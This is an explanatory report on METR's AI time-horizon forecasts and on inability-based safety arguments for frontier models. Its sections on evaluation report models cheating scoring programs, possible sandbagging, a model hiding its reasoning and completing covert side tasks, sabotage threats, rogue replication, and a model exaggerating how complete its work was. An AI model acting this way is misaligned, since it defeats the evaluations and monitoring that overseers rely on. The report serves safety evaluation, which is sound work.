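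In 2025 METR projected when AI would reach a one-month horizon, counting a month as 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new hires often finish settling in and start to be useful after about that long. An agent that could work that long might learn a project's background by itself, as an employee does.

Their central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. To get the interval, they repeatedly varied the tasks, runs, models, human times and fitting choices, and saw how far the date moved. The interval did not account for a change in the growth rate or a difference between METR's tasks and real work, which they considered the larger uncertainties. When they extended only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, but they trusted this result less because it was based on six models.

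The faster trend now looks like the better guide. From 27 hours in September 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month in June 2027. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would reach one month in March 2028, before the 80% interval begins, because horizons have already grown so much since 2025.

For the longest tasks in METR's new suite, Kinniment and colleagues projected that the trend would reach a 200-hour horizon in July 2027, an extrapolation they called naive. The date agrees with the table above. METR may find it hard to check, though, because its previous suite was unreliable above 16 hours, about half the length of that suite's longest task. If the same fraction applies to the new suite, its limit is a little over 100 hours, which the trend would reach around April 2027.

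Extending the suite again would be costly. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, so a single 200-hour attempt costs about $28,700. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost about $1.7 million, excluding failed attempts and payments to experts for marking the results.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Later models provide a test of METR's trends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, the best model of September 2026 would have reached about six hours. Versions of METR's paper put the doubling time among 2024 models at 104 or 143 days, which would have given about 40 or 15 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours, between those two. That measurement used a different set of tasks, but the long-run trend was probably much too slow.

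The release of Opus 4.6 led Ajeya Cotra to raise a forecast of the best time horizon at the end of 2026. Cotra's median in January was 24 hours, but in March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if METR could still measure it. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so reaching 100 would take just over three doublings in about 11 months, or one every three and a half months. The new guess therefore extended the recent pace from a higher starting point.

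That starting point was very uncertain. The low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and the same growth from there would reach only about 44 hours by the end of December. On the new suite, going from 27 hours in early September to 100 by the end of the year would require a doubling time of about 2.1 months, which is at the fast end of METR's interval for doubling time. The March guess therefore looks too high and the January one fairly good, though the change of suite makes both hard to judge.

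ryan_greenblatt and the team behind the AI 2027 scenario had both allowed for faster growth in 2025 than METR measured. In the thread started by tdo, one commenter expected GPT-5 to be the year's biggest release, and so doubted that any model would reach the scenario's four-hour 80% horizon by December. Another noted that AI 2027 had expected 85% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

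Naam calculates that the 80% horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is 111 times the one OpenAI reports from its own work and 114 times Google's. Yet the scenario's own authors estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was about five months ahead of it by November 2026. AI 2027 overestimated how long agents could work alone and, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, underestimated how much they would speed up research. Forecasting one is therefore a poor way to forecast the other.

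METR predicted this speed-up better. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's assessment of Anthropic and its 27-hour measurement came out in the same month.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

The main argument for faster growth is that AI now helps build its successors. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and Cotra thinks it already has. If better models make researchers faster, and they then build the next models sooner, each doubling takes less time than the last. Cotra warns that simply extending such compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop the pace from rising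 further.

Compounding makes little difference to the next few doublings. If the next one takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon would reach 200 hours in about nine and a half months, instead of ten and a half with a constant doubling time. It would reach 2,000 hours in 17 months instead of 22, and would become infinite after 36 months because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite time. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, 200 hours would take about 11 and a half months and 2,000 hours about 29. Whether growth is accelerating therefore matters much more for forecasts for 2028 than for whether AI can do five-week tasks in 2027.

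Cotra observed in March that longer work is usually easier to split up. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, and a day's work on a small browser game involves many decisions that affect one another. But a month-long software project often benefits from a design document and separate tickets. Very few jobs involve a year of work that is as hard to divide as an hour spent finding one bug, though a mathematician's work on a single conjecture may be an exception.

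On this view, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might need hardly any new skills to make progress on much larger projects. Some agents would act as managers, dividing the work and keeping records, and others would do the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a team rely on a general sense of the project that isn't written down in any ticket. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that sense might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could write far more documentation than any human team would.

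Splitting a project into pieces also doesn't remove the errors. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five pieces would complete all five only 33% of the time if its failures were independent. The benefit comes from checking each piece separately, so that one failure doesn't spoil the other four. This works better for software with good tests than for an investigation in which the second step depends on interpreting the first correctly.

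A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. If five people can finish a 200-hour project in a week, its team time is 40 hours, which is much closer to what agents can already do. METR tries to choose long tasks that are hard to split, so this argument applies less to its measured horizons than to the projects companies might give to agents.

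Kwa and colleagues give a more abstract reason why growth must eventually be faster than exponential. If an AI could do everything human experts can with at least 50% success, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate wouldn't fall below 50% at any task length. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such a system, the trend must bend upwards before then, though this argument doesn't establish when.

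People fail many long tasks, so a human-level agent need not succeed half the time at every length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Extrapolating this trend gives human-level performance in about 2026 or 2027.

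The faster growth comes largely from the shapes of the two curves. In METR's formula, a model's odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. People's success falls more slowly with length, so their odds can be written as (H/t)^b, with b smaller than β. The curves cross at a length proportional to h^(β/(β − b)). If that length doubles 3.6 times as fast as h, b is about 0.72 of β. If b were 0.8 of β, the crossing length would double five times as fast as h, and if b equaled β, the curves would never cross.

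The date when AI reaches human-level horizons therefore depends on a small difference between two uncertain slopes. The human slope is especially doubtful, since some people failed long tasks only because they followed METR's advice to give up on slow ones. This makes their success rate easier to match than what they could do on a job they had to finish.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Part of the recent speed-up may be temporary. Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that training models to act as agents might have given horizons a one-time boost by making the easiest improvements first. They thought it more likely that such training would keep raising the growth rate, and so far they have been right. They also expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat. Companies had increased the computing power used to train the best models at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and it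 was unclear whether they could increase it by many more factors of ten within five years, though better algorithms could make up for some of the shortfall.

Long tasks make reinforcement learning difficult because they give a model fewer scored results to learn from. In the time an agent spends on one 200-hour task, it could attempt many one-hour tasks and receive a score for each. A single pass or fail at the end of a long project also gives little indication of which decision was wrong. Scoring intermediate steps helps only if someone can tell early on whether a step was good, which is rarely possible for the choice of a new research direction, an example that Newsroom America takes from MIT Technology Review.

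This difficulty could delay progress on research judgment without slowing the gains on METR's main chart, because METR can include 200-hour tasks that a program can check. As the horizon on that chart grew longer, it would then become weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's work.

Computing power for experiments is another possible limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks, based on METR's findings at Anthropic, that the first link is much stronger than expected, and now expects full automation of AI research sooner.

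The middle link is less certain. Progress has already roughly doubled in speed, and computing power for experiments has not run out. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that scarce chips would prevent any acceleration, but a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also show up only in very large training runs, so agents could not find them by thinking harder about small ones. Davidson therefore accepts shorter timelines but considers a runaway intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

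Diminishing returns work in the same direction. For years, companies offset them by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Cotra points out that the number of researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

The evidence suggests that task length will keep doubling at close to the recent pace until it reaches 200 hours, because METR's estimate shows no slowdown yet and limits on computing power are unlikely to slow progress much within a year. Over six doublings, any of these effects could dominate, so neither a straight trend line nor a steadily bending one is very reliable.

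### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now expects research to be automated soon after METR's trend reaches 200 hours. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is much harder than junior-researcher work, so the forecast implies that agents will reach the junior level earlier.

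The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, put only a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest reason the group changed its mind was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Several of the five simpler methods use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or staff reports of their own productivity, and none extrapolates task length.

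| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Models' skill at research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's records of how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in research speed from each point | July or December 2027 |
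| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which software alone drives growth | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

The full model simulates how automation changes the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which is how they read METR's estimate. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date, because it implies slower growth than most of the futures that match November alone.

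The methods are independent of METR's chart, so someone who distrusts time horizons can't dismiss the forecast on that ground. They also use evidence closer to the work itself. But they are much less independent of one another, because most depend on how much faster Anthropic's research has become. Outsiders know about that speedup mainly from staff reports and from a METR assessment whose best evidence is secret.

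The full model's record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Either the model was badly wrong or Anthropic's estimate is too high. The filtered futures are the few in which an unlikely event happened, and their later years are reliable only if the model's error was in its settings, not its structure. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

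Their forecast also goes well beyond a simple extension of METR's trend. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the 50% horizon would be about 580 hours at the end of 2027, or three and a half working months. A team of AI agents with that horizon could conceivably replace the best researchers by splitting up longer projects, as Cotra describes. But it would also need research judgment, which was weak in 2026 tests, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of a straight line for research taste.

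### What a 200-hour horizon would mean

At a 200-hour horizon, a model would complete about half of METR-style tasks that take a skilled person five working weeks. Even that success rate would be valuable. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 data, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. If that held for longer tasks, an attempt at a job for which an expert would charge $28,700 would usually cost less than $2,900, and a company could afford several failures if it could recognise them.

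METR's times, however, come from people new to each problem. On METR's own code, such people took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratios held for 200-hour tasks, which is uncertain, an experienced team member could do each one in a day and a half to a week.

A junior researcher's five-week project differs from these tasks in several other ways. Kwa and colleagues list conditions that are common in real work but rare or absent in their original tasks: goals that no program can score, other people or agents to coordinate with, scarce resources, single mistakes with serious consequences, and an environment that changes during the work.

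Investigating why a model has got worse could involve all five. The supervisor wants an explanation, and no score shows whether it is the right one. Colleagues keep changing the training code, so the cause of a fault may change within days. The agent must decide whether its next experiment justifies using chips that another team is waiting for, and it could mistakenly delete the only copy of an earlier run. A model might pass half of METR's 200-hour tasks without facing any of these problems.

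METR has tried to measure their effect by checking each of its longer original tasks for 16 such features, which it calls "messiness" factors. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Each additional factor reduced the success rate by roughly 8%, after allowing for task length. If that trend continued, even the least messy research paper would cut an agent's success rate by about half or more. The size of this penalty is a guess, because it goes beyond the range of METR's data and messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation between tasks.

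Agents improved just as quickly on the messier tasks as on the others. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. If that pattern extends to real research, messiness would delay autonomous five-week projects until some number of doublings after the 200-hour date. METR's November 2026 judgment tests are a reason to doubt that it does. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed those tests, was not surprised that models fell short, and thinks that understanding such work will take much more research.

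## Task length as a premise in a claim of inability

An inability argument holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In 2025, when the best time horizons were two or three hours, METR made such an argument about OpenAI's GPT-5 and then about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In general form, it has four premises:

1. AI can set off dangerously fast self-improvement only if it can carry out research projects of at least some length L on its own.
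2. The model's measured time horizon is well below L.
3. The measurement did not understate what the model can do.
4. The gap between the horizon and L will last until the next assessment.

If all four premises are true, neither the model nor any successor that appears before the next assessment can set off dangerous self-improvement. The argument was fairly strong in 2025, but the form METR used no longer works for the best models of late 2026.

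### METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In August 2025 METR concluded that further "incremental" development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or through rogue replication, in which a model acquires the money and computers it needs to keep running outside human control. METR defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, which had lengthened the 50% horizon by about half.

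METR later acknowledged that this definition was circular. It reassures a company about the next model only if that model turns out to be a small improvement, which nobody knows in advance. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it therefore asked what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months.

| Estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or its successors | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
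| Measured | 2 h 42 min (95% interval 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min (2 to 17.4 hours) |
| Worst case by April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Upper limit under most ways of extrapolating | 20 h |

METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for catastrophic risk through either route, which makes 20 hours a lower limit on L. OpenAI also concluded that the model did not reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement.

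### Whether dangerous progress requires long projects

METR set its threshold for dangerous automation at AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast. It argued that agents with short horizons could not do this because people have to read, correct and understand the agents' code. In at least some areas, this takes more than 10% of the time people would need to write the code themselves, so a tenfold gain requires agents so reliable that people hardly check their work.

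METR also expected agents to be less useful in practice than on benchmarks. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In a randomised trial described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to do work on their own projects when they could use AI tools. The best agents at the time had time horizons of about an hour.

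The time people spend on review can fall, though. Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 review code changes, and Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. Less human review may let more mistakes through, but it removes much of the limit that METR relied on.

By May 2026, METR itself was arguing that full automation is the wrong thing to rule out. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how progress could still speed up massively at a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the research direction.

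Anthropic may already be partly in this position. METR thinks Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, and Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the speed takes ten times the research labour. If that estimate is right, Anthropic has reached METR's 2025 mark with agents that still need people for most of the work. The estimate is too uncertain to refute the first premise, but it is a good reason not to rest a safety claim on that premise alone.

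A company could also split a long project among many agents, except for the parts that can't be usefully divided. L should then be the length of the longest such part, which may be much shorter than the project. If a five-week investigation breaks into pieces of two or three days, with a reliable check after each, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a better than even chance of completing each piece.

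Some kinds of harm don't require a research project. An agent inside an AI company might need only minutes to falsify a safety result or plant a flaw in the code that trains the next model. METR mostly left such sabotage out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts that this kind of threat already applies to its models. Without relying on task length, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do and that known misalignment is unlikely to cause much harm.

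### How far a model is below the line

A model will still complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which by METR's formula implies a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task. That could be enough if the task can be attempted repeatedly and a program can recognise a correct result, although an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

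METR also tried the model on two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. Counting runs with an early version, the model failed all five attempts at each. At a true success rate of 16%, ten independent attempts would all fail about 17% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the model's success rate was below 16%.

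METR had very few tasks this long. To find the longest horizon its tasks could measure, it considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could therefore show that a model with a three-hour horizon was well below 20 hours, but it would have struggled to tell when a later model reached 20 hours.

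This became a practical problem within three months. A model that passes nearly every task in a test shows only a minimum level of ability, because only failures set an upper limit. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran up to 66 hours, so nobody could confidently claim from that measurement that the model was below 20 hours.

METR can restore the upper limit by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive. Two successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert time, or about $460,000 at the hourly rate that Kwa and colleagues use. If attempts failed as often as in METR's original study, the total would rise to more than 5,100 hours and about $740,000, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

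An AI company could easily afford this, so time is the greater obstacle. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says METR was already building longer tasks because models could complete many of the existing ones. METR's suite with tasks of up to 200 hours came out about a year later. At the recent pace, horizons grow about tenfold in that time, so tasks ten times too long for today's models may be only just long enough by the time the tasks are ready.

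### Whether the test understated the model

METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for attempts to exploit the scoring program. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real cheating and counted those as failures. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by earlier models.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring ability, but it could weaken an argument for inability, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. METR therefore repeated the calculation, counting the cheating runs as successes and leaving out the seven faulty tasks. The top of the resulting interval was 17.4 hours. That is under 20 hours, but at recent growth rates a model at that level would pass 20 hours in less than a month. METR considered the central figure of 5 hours 15 minutes far from concerning.

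A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning, including 31 from RE-Bench, and found no sign that the model had considered doing this. A monitor flagged seven of the transcripts, but manual review showed that all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

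If the model had held back on a tenth of those RE-Bench runs, a monitor that good would have had about a 92% chance of flagging at least one. The check is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent sandbagging that appears in the model's written reasoning, but much weaker evidence against sandbagging that the model keeps out of that reasoning.

Newer models may be better at doing so. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and its monitoring found no sandbagging. Still, reading a model's reasoning now gives less assurance than it did in 2025.

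Changing the scaffold nearly doubled o1's score on PaperBench, so users might get more out of a model after release than evaluators did before it. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) for each attempt and saw little benefit beyond five million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that condenses the earlier record when it grows too long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the model's time horizon with the Codex scaffold was under an hour.

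METR could not test every future scaffold, but a large enough margin below the 20-hour threshold can allow for them. A scaffold that doubled the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have raised it to 5 hours 24 minutes, still well below the threshold. The same improvement would put a model with a 12-hour horizon above it.

Several of METR's conclusions relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

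The work was also rushed. On 12 November, eight days after first getting access, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

### How long a margin lasts

METR resampled its data many times, and each sample gave an estimate of the model's horizon and of how fast OpenAI's horizons had grown. It moved the model's date back by 60 days in case OpenAI already had something as capable in internal use, then extended each growth trend to April 2026 to allow for progress over the following six months. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes.

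Another company's model, Opus 4.6, came close to this figure two months early, with a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. But it was measured on the newer suite, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the older one. Increasing METR's worst case by the same proportion would raise it to about 21 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was well below 21 hours, but the top of its interval was three times that. This is only a loose test, because METR made the forecast for OpenAI's models alone, but the forecast holds on the central estimate.

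By September 2026, ten months after the report, the best public horizon was 27 hours. To use the same argument, an evaluator would have to show that dangerous self-improvement requires much longer projects. A new L of 200 hours would give the same margin METR had in November 2025, when L was 20 hours and the horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. In both cases, L is about 7.4 times the horizon.

But the margin might not last as long. With METR's 60-day allowance, a six-month forecast covers about eight months of growth. In that time, the horizon would reach about 126 hours at a doubling time of 3.6 months, but almost 380 hours at 2.1 months, the fast end of METR's November interval. A worst case like the one in the 2025 report would exceed the 200-hour limit. Assessments every three months would lower that worst case to about 140 hours, if evaluators could finish each one in time and had enough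 long tasks to measure the result.

None of these forecasts covers a sudden break in the trend. METR said in 2025 that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could make its extrapolation wrong. It had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

### From automated tests to staff judgment

Anthropic ran out of useful automated tests in early 2026 because Opus 4.6 and other recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of its AI research tasks. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

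The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, and the other 15 participants all ended up below 50%.

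METR objected that "below 50%" was the lowest answer available. If all 16 people surveyed thought the chance was 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, even though 30% is far above the "very low" risk Anthropic wanted to establish. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording and Anthropic's follow-up may also have affected the answers. Anthropic explained in the introduction that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and it asked in one heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of the conversations. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason not to rely heavily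 on such impressions.

METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, in part because of its own tests and the lack of public reports, months after release, of the model automating any important field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model. It also depends on outsiders noticing, and they may not notice automation inside an AI company.

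Later in 2026, Anthropic assessed models against its newer, higher threshold, which concerns all its research staff. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers. At the end of that month, Anthropic (2026) ruled out Claude Sonnet 5 reaching the threshold because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Comparing a model with a stronger one is sound reasoning, but any mistake in judging the stronger model carries over to the other.

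By September, when it assessed Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had stopped running the old automated tests. Its main evidence was that staff who had used the model extensively in their own work did not find it close to replacing them, especially the more senior staff. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and ignored instructions. These faults would seriously limit a junior researcher, and an agent could show any of them on an hour-long task.

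Anthropic also used CoBench, a test built from faults its engineers had solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at an earlier date and has to find the cause of the fault. This resembles the supervisor's question about why a model has got worse. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, the older Mythos Preview 54.8% and an unreleased internal model 62.8%.

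CoBench doesn't require estimating how long each task takes people, but its pass mark is Anthropic's judgment rather than a measured human score. Its scores also don't always match how useful models are. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, perhaps because it ended its investigations sooner. Since the 85% mark is for replacing the whole research staff, a model could score below it and still match a new hire.

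METR's outside assessments changed in a similar way. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days of access, results from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with one of the company's researchers. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects "spanning multiple weeks". Although that conclusion is stated in terms of length, the evidence was mostly about judgment. The model was particularly impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where feedback is plentiful, but below expert level at open-ended research and at assessing conceptual arguments.

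For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers and thought full automation of AI research unlikely, though it was uncertain. METR had made these observations by 23 September, before finishing its broader study of Anthropic's pace of progress.

### Measures that do not use task length

Anthropic's main alternative is the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz quotes its August 2026 Risk Report, which describes a doubling of that pace as a possible early warning. The warning is meant to precede a far larger danger, a year in which AI-driven research has the same effect as multiplying computing resources by between a thousand and ten billion. Even so, Anthropic was less sure than before that its risk was low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most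 concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

A doubling is hard to detect quickly. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Mowshowitz equates one and a half points with about a month of progress, so that interval spans roughly seven months. Comparisons between models are probably more precise because the scores share many benchmarks, but it still takes several models to establish a trend.

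Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress since then had continued at the earlier rate. METR reached a different conclusion two months later, with newer models and more internal evidence. Anthropic had warned that its indicators lag and could miss a very recent acceleration. This lag is a serious weakness in an early warning if each improvement in AI helps produce the next one sooner.

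Output is quicker to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold rise in code merged per day almost certainly overstates the company's productivity gain.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast the technology is advancing, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table lists five of them, with the main difficulty in using each to judge automation.

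| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of people alone, agents alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Agents alone do as well as mixed teams | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Computing power needed for a fixed benchmark score | It falls much faster than in earlier years | People's ideas may be responsible |
| How researchers spend their time | They move from coding to checking AI work | Tracking raises privacy concerns |
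| Computing power as a share of research spending | It rises compared with spending on staff | The company may just be training larger models |
| Actions that agents may take without approval | The list grows to include important decisions | A company may trust agents before they are ready |

The closest substitute for a time horizon is to compare a researcher working with an agent to the agent working alone. If the pair gets much better results, the person is still contributing something that the agent lacks. If the agent does equally well alone on loosely specified projects, it may be ready to work without that person. Evaluators could use projects of any length, but they would have to pay for skilled people and would find open-ended work just as hard to score.

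Evaluators can measure a time horizon before a company releases or widely uses a model. Most of the other measures record automation after it has started, so they support a weaker claim than inability, namely that AI has not yet taken over much of the research. For that claim to be useful for safety, a company would have to decide in advance what it will do when the figures change.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If a company let AI take part in more high-stakes decisions while its staff found more defects in AI-written work, the combination would be a serious concern even if neither change looked alarming alone. METR has also begun to assess whole companies instead of single models. In its autumn 2025 progress report, METR planned to combine capability tests with extrapolation, evidence of real-world effects and information from the companies. Such an assessment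 can cover how a company uses and supervises its agents, but outsiders have to trust evidence they may never see.
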